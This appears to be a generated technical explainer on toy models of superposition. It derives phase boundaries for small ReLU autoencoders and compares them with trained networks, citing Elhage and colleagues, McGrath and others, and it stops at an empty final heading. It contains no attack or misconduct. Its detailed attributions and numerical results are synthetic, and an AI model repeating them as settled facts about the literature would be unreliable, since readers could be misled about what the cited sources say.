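# Checking trained toy superposition networks against their predicted phase diagrams

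## What does the toy network do, and what does its phase diagram show?

Toy models of superposition are very small neural networks trained to pass a made-up input through a narrow layer and reproduce it on the other side. Each coordinate of the input is a feature, and the input has more features than the layer has dimensions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the directions that stand for the features overlap. Researchers study it because it may explain why single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out what a network computes. Toy models help test this explanation because the experimenter chooses the features, whereas nobody has a list of the true features in a large network.

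Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the standard version of the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and drew phase diagrams for it. In physics, a phase diagram maps the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The diagrams for the toy network map how it stores a feature, depending on how often features occur and how much they matter. Elhage and colleagues made a derived version of each diagram by calculating which of several arrangements has the smallest error. They also made an observed version by training networks and inspecting the weights, and the two versions may differ.

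### The network and its data

The input x is a list of n independent features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active, is often more convenient to use.

A matrix of weights W, with m rows and n columns, turns the input into a hidden vector h = Wx. Because m is smaller than n, the hidden vector has fewer numbers than the input. The same matrix, transposed, then expands h back to n numbers, and the output is

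x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU is a function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. The bias b is a list of n constants, one added to each output before the ReLU acts. Training measures failure by a loss, the squared error summed over features:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over many inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily errors on feature i count. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes W and b in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

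Each column of W belongs to one feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction in the hidden layer along which feature i lies, and its length says how strongly the network stores that feature. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ.

The first term is the feature's own signal, which is reproduced exactly if the column Wᵢ has length 1. The second is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ. There would be no interference if all the columns were orthogonal, but an m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions.

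The bias has two uses. When the network does not store a feature, the bias can supply the feature's average value (p/2 for these data), which is the best constant guess. When many features crowd together, a slightly negative bias pushes small leaks below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. The negative bias also shrinks the real signal a little, so the weights have to grow to compensate.

Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU for comparison. This linear network keeps the m most important features and drops the others, however sparse the data. Storing more would make some feature directions overlap, and any overlap, positive or negative, produces an error whenever either feature is active. That error outweighs the benefit of storing an extra feature.

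### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU makes a negative overlap between features harmless for most inputs. The smallest example is an antipodal pair, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single hidden dimension. With weights W = [1, −1] and zero bias, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The table lists what happens at a sparsity of 0.8.

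| Active features | Probability | Hidden value | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.64 | 0 | (0, 0) | none |
| first only | 0.16 | x₁ | (x₁, 0) | none |
| second only | 0.16 | −x₂ | (0, x₂) | none |
| both | 0.04 | x₁ − x₂ | the difference in one place, 0 in the other | each output too low by the smaller of x₁ and x₂ |

The sign of the hidden value distinguishes the two features. If only the first is active, the second output is −x₁ before the ReLU, which sets it to the correct value, zero. If the two columns had the same sign, either feature alone would activate both outputs.

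Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². The alternative, W = [1, 0], gives the first feature the whole dimension and loses the second whenever it is active, which happens with probability p. As p shrinks, p² shrinks much faster, so sharing causes little error in sparse data. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the losses for a simplified case in which an active feature always has the value 1. The expected loss is 2p² for the shared arrangement and p for the dedicated one, so sharing has the lower loss when p is below 1/2. The survey also shows that without the ReLU, even the best linear readout of the same hidden value leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained at every sparsity.

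Small changes in what each arrangement is allowed to do can shift a boundary a long way. The crossover at 1/2, for example, assumes that the output for the dropped feature is always zero. If a bias sets that output to the feature's average instead, the error from dropping the feature falls from p to p(1 − p), and the crossover moves to p = 1/3 if the antipodal pair is unchanged.

Gradient descent finds the antipodal solution in easy cases. In the tutorial notebook *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, a two-feature network trained at a sparsity of 0.8 ended with weights of opposite sign. The same network trained on fully dense data did not, and it behaved roughly like a linear network.

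### Reading the outcome off the weights

A trained network either ignores a feature, stores it in superposition with others, or gives it a dedicated dimension, meaning a direction at right angles to all the other columns of W. Inspecting W is enough to tell which of the three has happened.

The length ‖Wᵢ‖ of column i is near 0 if the network ignores feature i and near 1 if it stores it. The feature's overlap with other features is the sum of the squared projections of the other columns onto the direction of column i: Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)², where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 when feature i has a dedicated dimension. When it is 1 or more, some combination of other features can drive output i as strongly as feature i itself.

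Capacity folds the two measurements into one number, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i. If a feature is at right angles to all the others, only its own term in the denominator is nonzero, so its capacity is 1. In an antipodal pair with columns 1 and −1, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1 + 1, so each feature has capacity 1/2. Three features spread evenly in a plane have capacity 2/3 each, and five have 2/5 each. For a column of exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, set the capacity to 0 by convention. They also proved that the capacities of all features add up to no more than the number of dimensions, so it is reasonable to describe features as competing for a budget. Elhage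 and colleagues had called the same quantity feature dimensionality, and Shi and colleagues show in one line of algebra that the two formulas are equivalent.

The lengths and signs of the columns still have to be checked, because capacity can be the same when they differ. Scaling all the weights up or down leaves capacity unchanged, so each feature in a pair with columns 0.1 and −0.1 also has capacity 1/2, though the network hardly stores either one. The formula also squares every overlap, so a pair pointing in opposite directions has the same capacity as a pair pointing the same way.

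### The axes of the diagram

The simplest phase diagram of Elhage and colleagues is for two features in one dimension. The first feature has an importance of 1. One axis shows the importance of the second, "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10. The other shows the density of both features, from 1.0, where each is active in every input, to 0.01, where each is active in one input in a hundred. Elhage and colleagues call this axis sparsity. The color at each point shows the condition of the extra feature, based on its length and its overlap.

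In dense data, the single dimension represents only the more important feature, so the extra feature switches from ignored to dedicated as its importance passes 1. In sparse data, the two features share the dimension. The more their importances differ, the sparser the data must be before sharing is worthwhile, because sharing makes the representation of the important feature less accurate in order to include one that matters little. The three regions meet at a triple point. A second diagram, with the same axes, covers three features in two dimensions.

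The lines between regions are the phase boundaries. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean a discontinuous change, in which the best weights jump from one arrangement to a quite different one as the line is crossed. They explicitly distinguish this from the technical sense in physics, where a sharp transition appears only in the limit of an infinitely large system. That limit does not apply to a network with two features and one hidden dimension. Later authors do use the physics sense. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) train the same model with 10,000 equally important features and report a phase transition in which the fraction of stored features rises continuously to 1 as the hidden layer widens. They note that the transition is strictly sharp only in the limit of large size.

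### Best candidate, true minimum, trained result

To derive the diagram for two features, Elhage and colleagues compared the losses of three arrangements: [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1]. The color of each point shows which arrangement has the lowest loss there. For three features in two dimensions, they compared four arrangements and said they had left out a fifth, in which all three features overlap jointly. A diagram derived this way shows only the best of the arrangements compared.

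The three candidate arrangements may not include the one with the lowest loss. Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, showed this for the two-feature case in a comment that Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper. He left out the bias, calculated the expected loss exactly for every pair of weights, and found a minimum unlike any of the three candidates. When the data are dense and both features are important, the best weights can be close to [0.71, 0.71]. Both features then point the same way, and each output is roughly the average of the two inputs.

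Suppose both features are always active and equally important, and the network has no biases. Then [1, 0] and [1, −1] each have an expected loss of 1/3, while the averaging arrangement has a loss of 1/12. With a bias, [1, 0] can output the constant 1/2 for the feature it drops, which lowers its loss to 1/12 as well. The true minimum therefore depends on the exact model, so a result for the version without biases may not hold for the version with them. McGrath also found that even where the true minimum looks like one of the candidates, its weights can differ in size from the round numbers on the list.

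Training may not reach the arrangement with the lowest loss. Gradient descent only moves downhill from where it starts, so it can settle in a local minimum, an arrangement that no small change of the weights improves, although a distant one has a lower loss. McGrath found two minima on the loss surface for some combinations of sparsity and importance. Near a boundary, the better minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which gradient descent ends up there. Most random starts would then lead to the worse arrangement. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with five features in two dimensions, where gradient descent rarely moved from one geometry to another and often stopped at suboptimal solutions. They trained each network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

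The true minimum loss is never higher than the loss of the best candidate or of the trained network, but either of those two can be lower than the other. So when an observed phase diagram differs from the derived one, the colors alone don't show whether the candidate list or the training is at fault, but comparing the losses can help. If the trained network has a lower loss than every candidate, the list was incomplete. If its loss is higher than the best candidate's, training failed to reach a better arrangement that was already on the list. Agreement between the diagrams doesn't prove that either is correct, because the list and the training runs can both miss the same better arrangement.

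## How are the phase boundaries derived?

Deriving a phase diagram requires a formula for the expected loss of each candidate arrangement. Boundaries lie where two of the formulas tie for the lowest value. For two features in one hidden dimension, the formulas are short enough to work out by hand. Elhage and colleagues use three candidates, W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and the antipodal pair W = [1, −1]. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I, and both have density p.

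### The cost of ignoring a feature

With W = [1, 0] and no bias on the first output, that output equals x₁ for every input, so the first feature adds nothing to the loss. The second column of W is zero, so the second output is a constant set by its bias. The best value for that bias is the second feature's mean, which leaves an error equal to that feature's variance.

A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3. The feature takes such a value with probability p and is otherwise zero, so its mean is p/2 and its mean square is p/3. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, p/3 − p²/4. Multiplying by the importance gives

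loss of [1, 0] = I(p/3 − p²/4).

The loss of [0, 1] is the same expression with an importance of 1, since it ignores the first feature instead.

### The cost of sharing the dimension

With both biases at zero, the antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active. Each output is then too low by the smaller of the two feature values, so the loss is p² times the weighted mean square of that smaller value.

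The smaller of two values exceeds some threshold t only if both do, which for two independent uniform values has probability (1 − t)². The probability density of the smaller value is therefore 2(1 − t), and its mean square is

∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6.

Both outputs have this error, one with weight 1 and the other with weight I, so

loss of [1, −1] = (1 + I)p²/6.

The fraction 1/6 depends on how active features are distributed. Elhage and colleagues call their uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and say an exponential or power law would also be natural. In the simplified case of Shi and colleagues, where an active feature always equals 1, two active features cancel completely and the network loses both. This raises the loss from collisions relative to the loss from ignoring a feature, which is why the crossover for equal importance is at p = 1/3 with a mean bias, compared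 with 4/7 for uniform values.

### Where the costs cross

When I is below 1, ignoring the second feature is cheaper than ignoring the first, so the pair only has to beat [1, 0]. Setting (1 + I)p²/6 equal to I(p/3 − p²/4), dividing by p and multiplying by 12 gives 2(1 + I)p = 4I − 3Ip, and so

p = 4I/(2 + 5I) for I ≤ 1.

When I is above 1, the pair has to beat [0, 1], and the same steps give

p = 4/(5 + 2I) for I ≥ 1.

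Sharing has the lowest loss of the three at densities below the boundary.

| Importance of second feature | Cheapest alternative to sharing | Sharing is best below p = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ignore the second | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | ignore the second | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | ignore the second | 0.44 |
| 1 | ignore either | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 2 | ignore the first | 0.44 |
| 5 | ignore the first | 0.27 |
| 10 | ignore the first | 0.16 |

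The table is symmetric because only the ratio of the two importances matters. Making the second feature ten times as important as the first gives the same problem as making it a tenth as important, with the features swapped.

For example, at a sparsity of 0.8 (p = 0.2) and I = 0.5, ignoring the second feature gives a loss of 0.028 and sharing gives 0.010, so sharing is clearly better. At I = 0.1, ignoring it gives 0.0057 and sharing gives 0.0073, so ignoring it is better. Collisions still damage the first feature as much as before, but storing the second now reduces the loss much less.

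At I = 1, ignoring the first feature gives the same loss as ignoring the second, whatever the density. In dense data, a vertical line at I = 1 therefore separates the region where the second feature is ignored from the region where it has the dimension to itself. The line ends at the triple point, p = 4/7, where sharing the dimension gives the same loss as the other two arrangements, about 0.109.

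The lowest available loss doesn't jump at a boundary, because the two arrangements have the same loss there, but its slope does. At I = 1, the boundary is at a density of p = 4/7. As the density rises through that point, the loss of the pair grows at a rate of 2p/3 = 8/21, and the loss of ignoring a feature grows at 1/3 − p/2 = 1/21, so the slope of the lowest loss drops by a factor of eight. Physicists call a transition with such a kink first-order, and Elhage and colleagues use this argument to classify theirs. The best weights jump at the same point, from [1, −1] to [1, 0] or [0, 1].

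The weights on the list are fixed, so the best entry can only change by a jump. The argument therefore can't rule out a gradual change from one arrangement into another, which would need intermediate weights that aren't on the list.

### How much the bias matters

The mean bias on the ignored feature is a choice, and another one moves the boundary. If the bias must be zero, an ignored feature always has an output of zero, and the cost of ignoring the second feature rises from its variance to its mean square, Ip/3. Equating this with the cost of the pair gives

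p = 2I/(1 + I) for I ≤ 1,

and 2/(1 + I) for I ≥ 1. The boundary at I = 0.1 barely moves, from 0.16 to 0.18, but at I = 0.5 it goes from 0.44 to 0.67, and at I = 1 from 0.57 to 1. Two equally important features should then share the dimension at every density below 1, and the triple point moves to the edge of the diagram. The bias saves Ip²/4, which is tiny compared with Ip/3 in sparse data, so for small I both formulas approach p = 2I.

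In their paper, Elhage and colleagues list the weights of the three candidates but not the biases, and they leave the closed-form losses to a linked notebook. It is unclear from the paper whether the notebook sets the bias for an unstored feature to that feature's mean or to zero. One of the paper's experiments fits the mean, because a trained network with 20 features and five dimensions had biases of zero for the features it stored and the expected value for the others. The triple point of a derived diagram shows which convention was used, since it is at p = 4/7 for the mean and p = 1 for zero.

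Another derivation drops the bias from the model and lets the weights vary freely. Gerraty (2023) did this for two features of equal importance in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, the slides of a short talk on toy models of superposition. Splitting the loss by which features are active, and then by the signs of the two weights, gives an exact expression for the loss at every W. The loss has two kinds of minimum, an antipodal pair and the averaging arrangement [0.71, 0.71] that McGrath had also found. Their losses cross at a sparsity of about 0.418 (a density of 0.582), but both remain local minima at all sparsities between 0 and 1.

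A model without biases gives almost the same answer as the mean convention, 0.582 against 0.571, because its averaging arrangement has the same expected error as ignoring one feature and outputting its mean. Each output in that arrangement is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which misses the target by half the difference between the features, so the expected total error is p/3 − p²/4. The remaining gap arises because Gerraty lets the pair's weights grow. At the crossing they are about ±1.06 instead of ±1, which restores some of the signal lost in collisions.

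The mean convention slightly disadvantages the pair, because it tunes the bias of the ignored feature but leaves the pair's biases at zero. If the pair has weights [0.71, −0.71] and a bias of p/2 on both outputs, again with equal importance, each output misses its target by half of x₁ + x₂ − p before the ReLU. The expected total error is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as for ignoring a feature. The ReLU reduces this error whenever it replaces a negative output with zero, which happens for some inputs at any density below 1. A pair with adjusted weights and biases therefore beats ignoring a feature at all those densities. The triple point at 4/7 is correct for the three listed candidates, but not for the true minimum of a network with biases.

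### Three features in two dimensions

In the second diagram, two features have importance 1 and the "extra" third feature has importance I. Elhage and colleagues label each arrangement by the input direction that W maps to a hidden vector of zero. If that direction is [0, 0, 1], for example, the third feature is not represented. If it is [0, 1, 1], the second and third features cancel when they are equally active, so they form an antipodal pair.

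Features at right angles do not interfere, so the losses for one dimension still apply. When each ignored feature has a bias equal to its mean and the other features have no bias, the four candidates compare as follows.

| Ignored direction | Extra feature | Other two features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | ignored | both dedicated | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| [1, 0, 0] | dedicated | one ignored, one dedicated | p/3 − p²/4 |
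| [0, 1, 1] | paired with one of the others | one paired, one dedicated | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| [1, 1, 0] | dedicated | paired with each other | p²/3 |

When I is below 1, the best arrangement either ignores the extra feature or pairs it, and the boundary between these options is the same curve as before, p = 4I/(2 + 5I). When I is above 1, the extra feature is the most important of the three and has a dedicated dimension in both of the best arrangements. Its importance then doesn't affect which arrangement is better, so the boundary is a horizontal line at p = 4/7. Crossing this line changes only how the network stores the other two features. Below p = 4/7, a vertical line at I = 1 separates the two paired arrangements, so four regions meet at a single point.

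The arrangement missing from the list does not represent the input direction [1, 1, 1], and its three features point to the corners of a triangle. If the triangle is equilateral, the feature directions are 120° apart and each pair has an overlap of −1/2. Shi and colleagues show that when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference on the other two outputs, so the reconstruction is exact at any value. They also show that when all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features.

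The loss of the regular triangle, with columns of length 1 and no bias, comes from the same kind of integral as the pair's. When two features are active, each of their outputs is too low by the smaller of its own value and half the other's, which has a mean square of 1/16. When all three are active, the mean square error is 1/6 per feature. Adding up the cases for equal importance gives a loss of 3p²/8 + p³/8. One antipodal pair plus a dedicated feature has a loss of p²/3, which is lower at every density. Two active features interfere less in a triangle than in an antipodal pair, but the triangle has three pairs of features that can interfere instead of one. This version of the triangle doesn't have the lowest loss at any other value of I either, so adding it to the list would not have changed the diagram.

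That result is in tension with a later remark by Elhage and colleagues, who find it unsurprising that the equilateral triangle is the optimal strategy for three equally important and equally sparse features. For very sparse uniform data, the pair plus the dedicated feature has about 11% lower loss than the triangle. For dense data, if the triangle's columns shrink to a length of about 0.82 and each output has a bias of p/2, the triangle's loss before the ReLU equals the loss from ignoring one feature, and the ReLU lowers it further. Near I = 1, the omitted triangle can therefore have a lower loss than both of the derived diagram's candidates for dense data.

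### Sorting the loss by the number of active features

Comparing candidates one by one becomes impractical with many features. Elhage and colleagues use an expansion that shows which kinds of error matter at high sparsity, for any number n of features:

L = SⁿL₀ + pSⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²Sⁿ⁻²L₂ + … + pⁿLₙ.

Here Lₖ is the loss summed over every pattern with exactly k active features, averaged over the features' values. The factor in front is the probability of any one such pattern. For the antipodal pair in one dimension, L₀ and L₁ are zero and L₂ is (1 + I)/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6, as before. If the network instead ignores the second feature and has zero bias, L₁ is I/3, so the loss begins with a term in p instead of p². The antipodal pair therefore has the lower loss when p is small enough, however unequal the two importances are.

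The first term, L₀, is the loss on an empty input. It equals the sum of ReLU(bᵢ)², a penalty on positive biases. The next term has two parts:

L₁ = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ Iᵢ(x − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ))² dx + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ∫₀¹ Iⱼ ReLU((Wⱼ · Wᵢ)x + bⱼ)² dx.

The first sum measures the network's error in reproducing the active feature. Elhage and colleagues call the gain from reducing this error "feature benefit". The second sum measures interference on the outputs of the inactive features. With zero biases, only positive overlaps add to this interference.

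Both the triangle and the pair with a dedicated feature have an L₁ of zero, so the choice between them in sparse data depends on L₂. This tie at zero is impossible with more than 2m features in m dimensions, because at most 2m directions, arranged as m antipodal pairs, can avoid positive overlap. Five features in a plane exceed that limit. In a regular pentagon, neighboring features overlap positively, and the network needs negative biases to suppress the resulting errors.

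If all stored features have equal importance and columns of length 1, and the biases are zero, the first sum in L₁ is constant. Only the interference can then be reduced, by spreading the columns out as points on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electric charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. The comparison is a reason to expect regular shapes such as pentagons among the best arrangements.

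The more features there are, the sparser the data must be for L₁ to dominate. Inputs with two active features are (n − 1)p/(2S) times as common as inputs with one. At a density of 0.01, this ratio is about 1/200 for two features, 1/10 for 20 features, and 2 for 400 features. L₁ therefore dominates safely only when the expected number of active features, np, is well below 1. Guo and colleagues, who study much larger networks, measure sparsity by np and assume only that it is far smaller than n.

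Elhage and colleagues argue that L₁ can remain a useful guide beyond that range because trained networks often arrange features so that each one interferes with only a few others. In a layer of antipodal pairs, for example, a feature receives interference only when its partner is active, which happens with probability p no matter how many features the network stores.

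## How closely did the first trained networks match the derived boundaries?

Elhage and colleagues printed an observed diagram next to each derived one, and the two look much alike, with the same kinds of region and abrupt changes between them. They gave no number for the agreement, such as the share of points where the two diagrams show the same arrangement, or the density at which trained networks switch, so the case for a match rests on comparing the diagrams by eye.

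### The training experiments of 2022

For the diagram of two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance (0.1 to 10) and density (1 to 0.01), discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. According to their contribution notes, Chris Olah ran the training with help from Nelson Elhage, and Martin Wattenberg introduced the exact losses used for the derived diagrams.

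An average of nine runs shows what training typically produces, which may not be the best arrangement it can reach. Discarding one run in ten removes only some of the failures. If one start in five ends in a worse arrangement, about 12% of the remaining runs are still failures. In their later experiment with five features, the team kept only the run with the lowest loss, which is a better way to look for the true minimum.

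The clearest difference between the two diagrams is near the triple point. The derived regions meet there at a sharp corner, but the observed colors blur into each other. Averaging alone could cause this. If five of the nine networks ignore the extra feature (length 0) and four store it fully (length 1), the average length is 0.44. The average would be the same if all nine networks settled at a length of 0.44, but then the best weights really would be intermediate.

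In his comment on the paper, McGrath attributed the blurry region to intermediate weights, because the minimum on his exact loss surfaces moves smoothly through weight space as the sparsity changes. Elhage and colleagues welcomed the clarification. However, McGrath left out the biases that the trained networks have. Without a bias, [1, 0] is not a minimum at any density. Giving the second feature a small positive weight ε lowers the loss by about Iεp²/2, because the first feature then supplies part of the second feature's missing average. In a network with biases, the bias already supplies that average, so the blur needs a separate explanation.

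The second experiment has three features in two dimensions and varies the importance of the third. Elhage and colleagues again concluded from the pair of diagrams that there is a phase change between different ways of storing features. This test is weaker than it looks because the color depends only on the third feature's length and overlap. When that feature is the most important of the three, it has a dedicated dimension on both sides of the derived horizontal boundary at p = 4/7, so the color can't show whether trained networks change how they store features there.

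### Who repeated the diagrams

Several outside researchers repeated parts of the work before publication. Of those who commented on the paper, only McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, said they had repeated the phase diagrams. Sachan reproduced every plot in that part of the paper. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced other results, including the clustering of capacities at simple fractions. Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn also said they had repeated other parts.

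These repetitions are good evidence against a bug because, as Elhage and colleagues note, the outside researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. The repetitions are weaker evidence for the derived boundary, since newly trained networks can reproduce the observed diagram perfectly even if the list of candidates is incomplete.

A later personal notebook, *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024), was meant to replicate every plot in the 2022 paper. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares ordinary networks with networks split into several "experts", and includes an ordinary network with two features in one dimension. All the ordinary networks showed a clear phase change. In the two-feature case, the network left out the last feature when sparsity was low, as the derived diagram predicts when that feature is the less important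 one. The comparison with the 2022 results is again visual.

Sachan also found that the diagrams look quite different when another activation function replaces the ReLU. Scherlis and colleagues, including Sachan, followed this up by training the model of Elhage and colleagues with six features, in both three and five dimensions. They used ReLU, GeLU (a smoother function similar to ReLU) and a quadratic function. In a large region of the diagram, the feature whose importance they varied had a capacity close to 1/2, which they attributed to antipodal pairs. They marked this region with contours at capacities of 0.47 and 0.53.

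When this feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others, it still shared a dimension with three dimensions available but not with five. This difference fits the reasoning behind the derived diagrams. With six features in five dimensions, the important one can have a dimension to itself and only two of the others need to share. In three dimensions, giving it its own dimension leaves two for the other five features, and only four of those fit as antipodal pairs.

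The same group also made a comparison that doesn't depend on a list of candidates. Their own toy model sums the squares of its hidden values to predict a weighted sum of squared features. Interference affects this model's loss only through the capacities, so they could find the best allocation over all possible weights. That allocation depends on the kurtosis k, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is high for sparse features.

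For six features and three hidden neurons, with five of the features at importance 1, their formulas predict that the network will ignore the sixth feature if its importance is below 10/(3k + 1) and give it a dedicated dimension if its importance is above 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4). At k = 9, for example, the feature should share dimensions if its importance is between about 0.36 and 1.82. The group trained networks on the same grid and reported that the results confirmed the predictions, though they too published diagrams without a score for the match. This is a stronger test of theory against training than the 2022 one, but it uses a different model. Shi and colleagues warn against applying such boundaries to other models, because the boundaries depend on the feature distribution, activation function and objective.

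### Is ignoring a feature really a minimum?

One can check the derived boundary for the ReLU model without training a network by testing whether a small change to a candidate's weights lowers its loss. The following unpublished calculation starts from W = [1, 0], with the second output's bias at the mean p/2, and gives the second feature a small weight −ε.

The second output now contains a faint copy of its feature, ε²x₂. That removes 2ε² of the feature's variance from the error, but interference from the first feature adds ε² back. If the bias adjusts to the new average, the net gain is

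Iε²(p/3 − p²/4).

The first output suffers interference of size εx₂ when both features are active. When only the second is active, the output would be negative, so the ReLU removes the error. This gives a cost of ε²p²/3. Raising the first weight slightly, so that its square is 1 + 3pε/4, recovers some of the lost signal and leaves a cost of

ε²p(p/3 − 3p²/16).

Ignoring the feature is stable only if the cost is larger than the gain, which means

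I < p(16 − 9p)/(16 − 12p).

For equal importance, [1, 0] is not a minimum below p ≈ 0.75, but it has a lower loss than [1, −1] down to the candidate boundary at 0.57. Between those two densities, the best weights must therefore be something not on the list of candidates.

This calculation holds the first output's bias at zero, but the trained networks can adjust both biases. If the first bias is also free, ignoring one of two equally important features is unstable at every density below 1, for the same reason that a pair with weights [0.71, −0.71] and biases of p/2 has a lower loss than ignoring a feature. Without the ReLU, every W of length 1 has the same loss with its best biases, so turning W from [1, 0] toward [0.71, −0.71] doesn't raise the loss. As soon as W turns slightly, the first output is sometimes negative when the first feature is inactive, and the ReLU lowers the loss by setting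 it to zero.

| Importance of second feature | Sharing beats ignoring below p = | Ignoring is unstable below p =, first bias fixed at 0 | Ignoring is unstable below p =, both biases free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 1 |

With the first bias fixed, the stability line crosses the candidate boundary exactly at I = 1/2 and p = 4/9. Freeing the bias moves the crossing slightly, to about I = 0.47. Swapping the two features gives the same results for importances above 1.

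At the triple point, an antipodal pair with weights of ±0.92 and a bias of 0.17 on both outputs has a loss of 0.094, 14% below the three candidates' loss of 0.109.

The unstable region also has roughly the right shape to explain the blur. With both biases free, the candidate that drops the less important feature is unstable for importances between about 0.63 and 1.58 at p = 0.57. The range narrows to 0.82–1.22 at p = 0.75 and to 0.94–1.06 at p = 0.9, so the region is a wedge around the line I = 1 that widens toward the triple point. Within it, the best weights for the extra feature can have a length between 0 and 1, which would produce intermediate colors even if all nine networks agreed. So McGrath's explanation, or something close to it, probably still holds when biases are added. Confirming this would require the weights of the individual runs, because a mixture of different outcomes could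 still contribute to the blur.

### Where training can stay in the worse arrangement

At low importance, the two lines are in the opposite order. With I = 0.1, sharing has the lower loss below p = 0.16, but ignoring the second feature remains a local minimum down to about p = 0.10. Between those two values, a network that starts close enough to [1, 0] will stay near it, even though sharing would give a lower loss.

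At p = 0.12, for instance, ignoring the feature gives a loss of 0.0036 and sharing gives 0.0026, so a network that stays at [1, 0] has a loss about 38% higher than one that shares. To leave [1, 0], the network would need a second weight large enough that storing the feature lowers the loss more than the resulting interference raises it. A small second weight ε raises the loss overall, because both effects grow with ε² and the interference is the larger one.

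Near the triple point, trained networks can do better than every listed candidate, but between densities 0.10 and 0.16 they can do worse than one of them. The observed boundary could then lie anywhere in that band, depending on how many random starts lead to each arrangement. The colors might not show the band at all, because it takes up only about a tenth of the height of a logarithmic density axis from 1 to 0.01.

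Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features in two dimensions, keeping four features at a density of 0.05 and varying the density of the fifth. With equal densities, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Once the fifth feature is about 2.5 times as rare as the others, two antipodal pairs, which leave out the fifth feature, have a lower loss. Because gradient descent often stopped in the worse of these two arrangements, the team could plot the loss of each on both sides of the change and see the curves cross. The crossing locates the boundary from trained networks without relying on their average behavior. The paper gives no such curves for the diagrams with two and three features.

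### The missing triangle

The list for three features in two dimensions omits the triangle, which Elhage and colleagues later call optimal for three equally important, equally sparse features. The omission doesn't matter for very sparse data, because an antipodal pair plus a feature with its own dimension has about 11% lower loss than the triangle.

Training is also unlikely to stop at the triangle in such data. Widening one of the triangle's angles from 120° to 180° while keeping the other two equal turns it into the pair plus the dedicated feature. When two features have an overlap of −g and are both active, each output has a mean square error of g²/3 − g³/6, and summing this over the three pairs of features gives the loss at every angle. The loss rises by only about 0.02% until the widening angle reaches roughly 125°, then falls continuously until it reaches 180°. The triangle is therefore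 an extremely shallow local minimum, and random variation between training batches would probably be enough to push a network out of it.

The triangle can have the lower loss in dense data, but only by a small margin. At p = 0.8 and equal importance, a triangle with columns of length 0.82 and biases of p/2 has a loss of about 0.104. Ignoring one feature gives 0.107, and the listed antipodal pair, with columns of length 1 and no bias, gives 0.213. A pair with weights of ±0.71 and biases of p/2 has a loss of 0.106, still slightly above the triangle's.

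The observed diagram is poorly suited to detecting triangles. If every network trained on sparse data paired two of three equal features and gave the third a dedicated dimension, the extra feature would, by symmetry, be in the pair in two thirds of the runs. Its average capacity would then be 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, exactly the capacity of a feature in an equilateral triangle. The overlap that Elhage and colleagues used for the colors does differ, averaging 2/3 for this mixture of runs and 1/2 for a triangle with columns of length 1. But with nine runs, the random variation in the mixture's average is about 0.16, nearly as large as the difference. Plotting the three columns from each run would make it easy to tell a triangle from a right-angled arrangement.

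## How sharp are the boundaries?

The boundaries in a derived diagram are perfectly sharp because its list of arrangements is fixed. The softer edges in observed diagrams can come from gradual changes in the best weights, or from averaging runs that jump at different points because they have different seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting weights and data).

Plotting the runs separately would show whether they jump or change gradually. Runs that jump would form two clusters, one growing as the other shrinks, while gradual change would produce a single cluster that moves.

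Another test is whether the lowest loss has a kink at the boundary, which it does if the solution jumps there but not if it changes gradually. This test uses only the best run at each point, so failed runs don't affect it as long as one run there succeeds.

### The collapse of a pentagon

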